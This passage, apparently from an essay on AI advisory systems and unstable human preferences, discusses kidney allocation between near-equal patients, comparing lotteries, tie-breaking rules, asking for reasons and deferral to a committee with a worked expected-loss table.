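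Either a fixed tie-breaking rule or a lottery would satisfy it. A rule that always favors the patient who has waited longer is easy to predict and check, but it gives all 100 kidneys to patients like A, even though the claims were nearly equal. A fair lottery gives every patient the same chance, and its results can't depend on the time of day, as the woman's answers can. But it sometimes gives the kidney to the patient with the slightly weaker claim.

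Officials would also have to decide how close two patients' scores must be to hold a lottery. If they held an even lottery whenever the scores were within 0.5 points, a patient who was 0.49 behind would have a 50% chance and one who was 0.51 behind would have none. They could avoid this jump by letting the odds change gradually with the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, which would give a patient who was one point ahead a 73% chance. But the formula only describes how often people pick each patient, so officials would need a separate reason to give patients those chances.

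When Clara changes her mind, a personal aid can follow her new view the next morning, but a public rule should change for everyone on an announced date, and for reasons that other people can examine. Otherwise, patients assessed in the same week would face different standards.

A rule that treats like cases alike can still be unjust. Treating like cases alike also doesn't require everyone consulted about the rule to have a settled opinion. If the woman has no view on how to weigh dependents, a personal aid may need to help her form one, since she has to decide something. A public consultation can record that she has no view and rely on other people's answers.

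### Acting when the cause is unknown

The system often won't know why a person's answers vary. Suppose the woman now sits on a hospital's allocation committee and has judged a pair like A and B ten times, choosing A six times and B four times in no clear order. A kidney has arrived, and the system that advises her has to respond.

It could act now on her six-to-four lead, ask her once more, ask for her reasons, or return the decision to the whole committee. The best choice depends on how much harm an error or a delay would do. The following numbers are invented. There is a 50% chance that one patient has a stronger claim by her own considered priorities. In that case, giving the kidney to the other patient would lose 1 point, which is worth ten years of life on her original weights. When one claim is stronger, the patient in the lead is the right one 80% of the time, so the overall chance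 of an error is 10%.

Asking once more would not help if the system only counted the new answer, because A would still be ahead, by seven to four or six to five. Asking for reasons takes 15 minutes and, we can assume, halves the chance of an error. A committee of five takes three hours to meet. If each member independently recognizes a stronger claim 80% of the time, the majority does so 94% of the time, which cuts the overall chance of an error to about 3%.

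The last three columns add the expected loss from errors to the loss from delay.

| Response | Chance of error | Kidney has just arrived (0.02 points lost per hour) | Kidney is nearly unusable (0.5 points lost per hour) | Committee is writing a policy (no loss from delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the current lead | 10% | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 |
| Ask once more and count the answer | 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
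| Ask for reasons | 5% | **0.06** | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Return it to the committee | 3% | 0.09 | 1.53 | **0.03** |

Asking for reasons is best when the kidney has just arrived, acting at once is best when it is about to become unusable, and the committee is best when nobody is waiting. The system can rank these options without knowing the cause of the inconsistency. If one claim were certain to be stronger, every chance of error would double, but asking for reasons would still narrowly beat the committee when the kidney had just arrived.

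Reasons help partly because they can change the diagnosis. "I misread the years" suggests a slip, "either would be fine" a lottery, and "I no longer think dependents should count" a change of mind. The system should ask for her reasons before showing her the earlier answers, because people can sincerely defend choices they never made. If her reasons don't settle the matter, asking her alone to decide again may only produce an eleventh answer that is as likely to vary as the first ten. The committee does better in the example because its members' errors partly cancel out, which they would not do if everyone had read the same misleading summary.

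An immediate lottery would have a 25% chance of error, compared with 10% for following her lead. By her own priorities, the lottery is the worst option unless the kidney is nearly unusable, in which case waiting for the committee is worse. A hospital might still hold a lottery for the sake of equal treatment, but that would be a policy decision rather than an estimate of what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule for cases where a person's possible selves disagree. The system may act only if every self would find the result at least as good as if the system did nothing. Among the permitted actions, it should pick one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another.

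If the system does nothing, the kidney still goes to someone. Suppose the hospital's existing rule would give it to patient D, who has waited three years and would gain ten. On days when the woman goes only by waiting time, she ranks A above D and considers B and D equal. On days when she goes only by years gained, she ranks B above D and considers A and D equal. Both A and B therefore pass the test. The cautious rule excludes D, but the system still has to choose between A and B, as it did at the start.

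Kanwal and Tran advise keeping a person's future options open when their preferences are unstable. A committee writing a policy can do this by adopting a provisional rule with a review date. A transplant can't be provisional, so the system should settle as much as it can before a kidney arrives, including who decides if the woman's answers still conflict.
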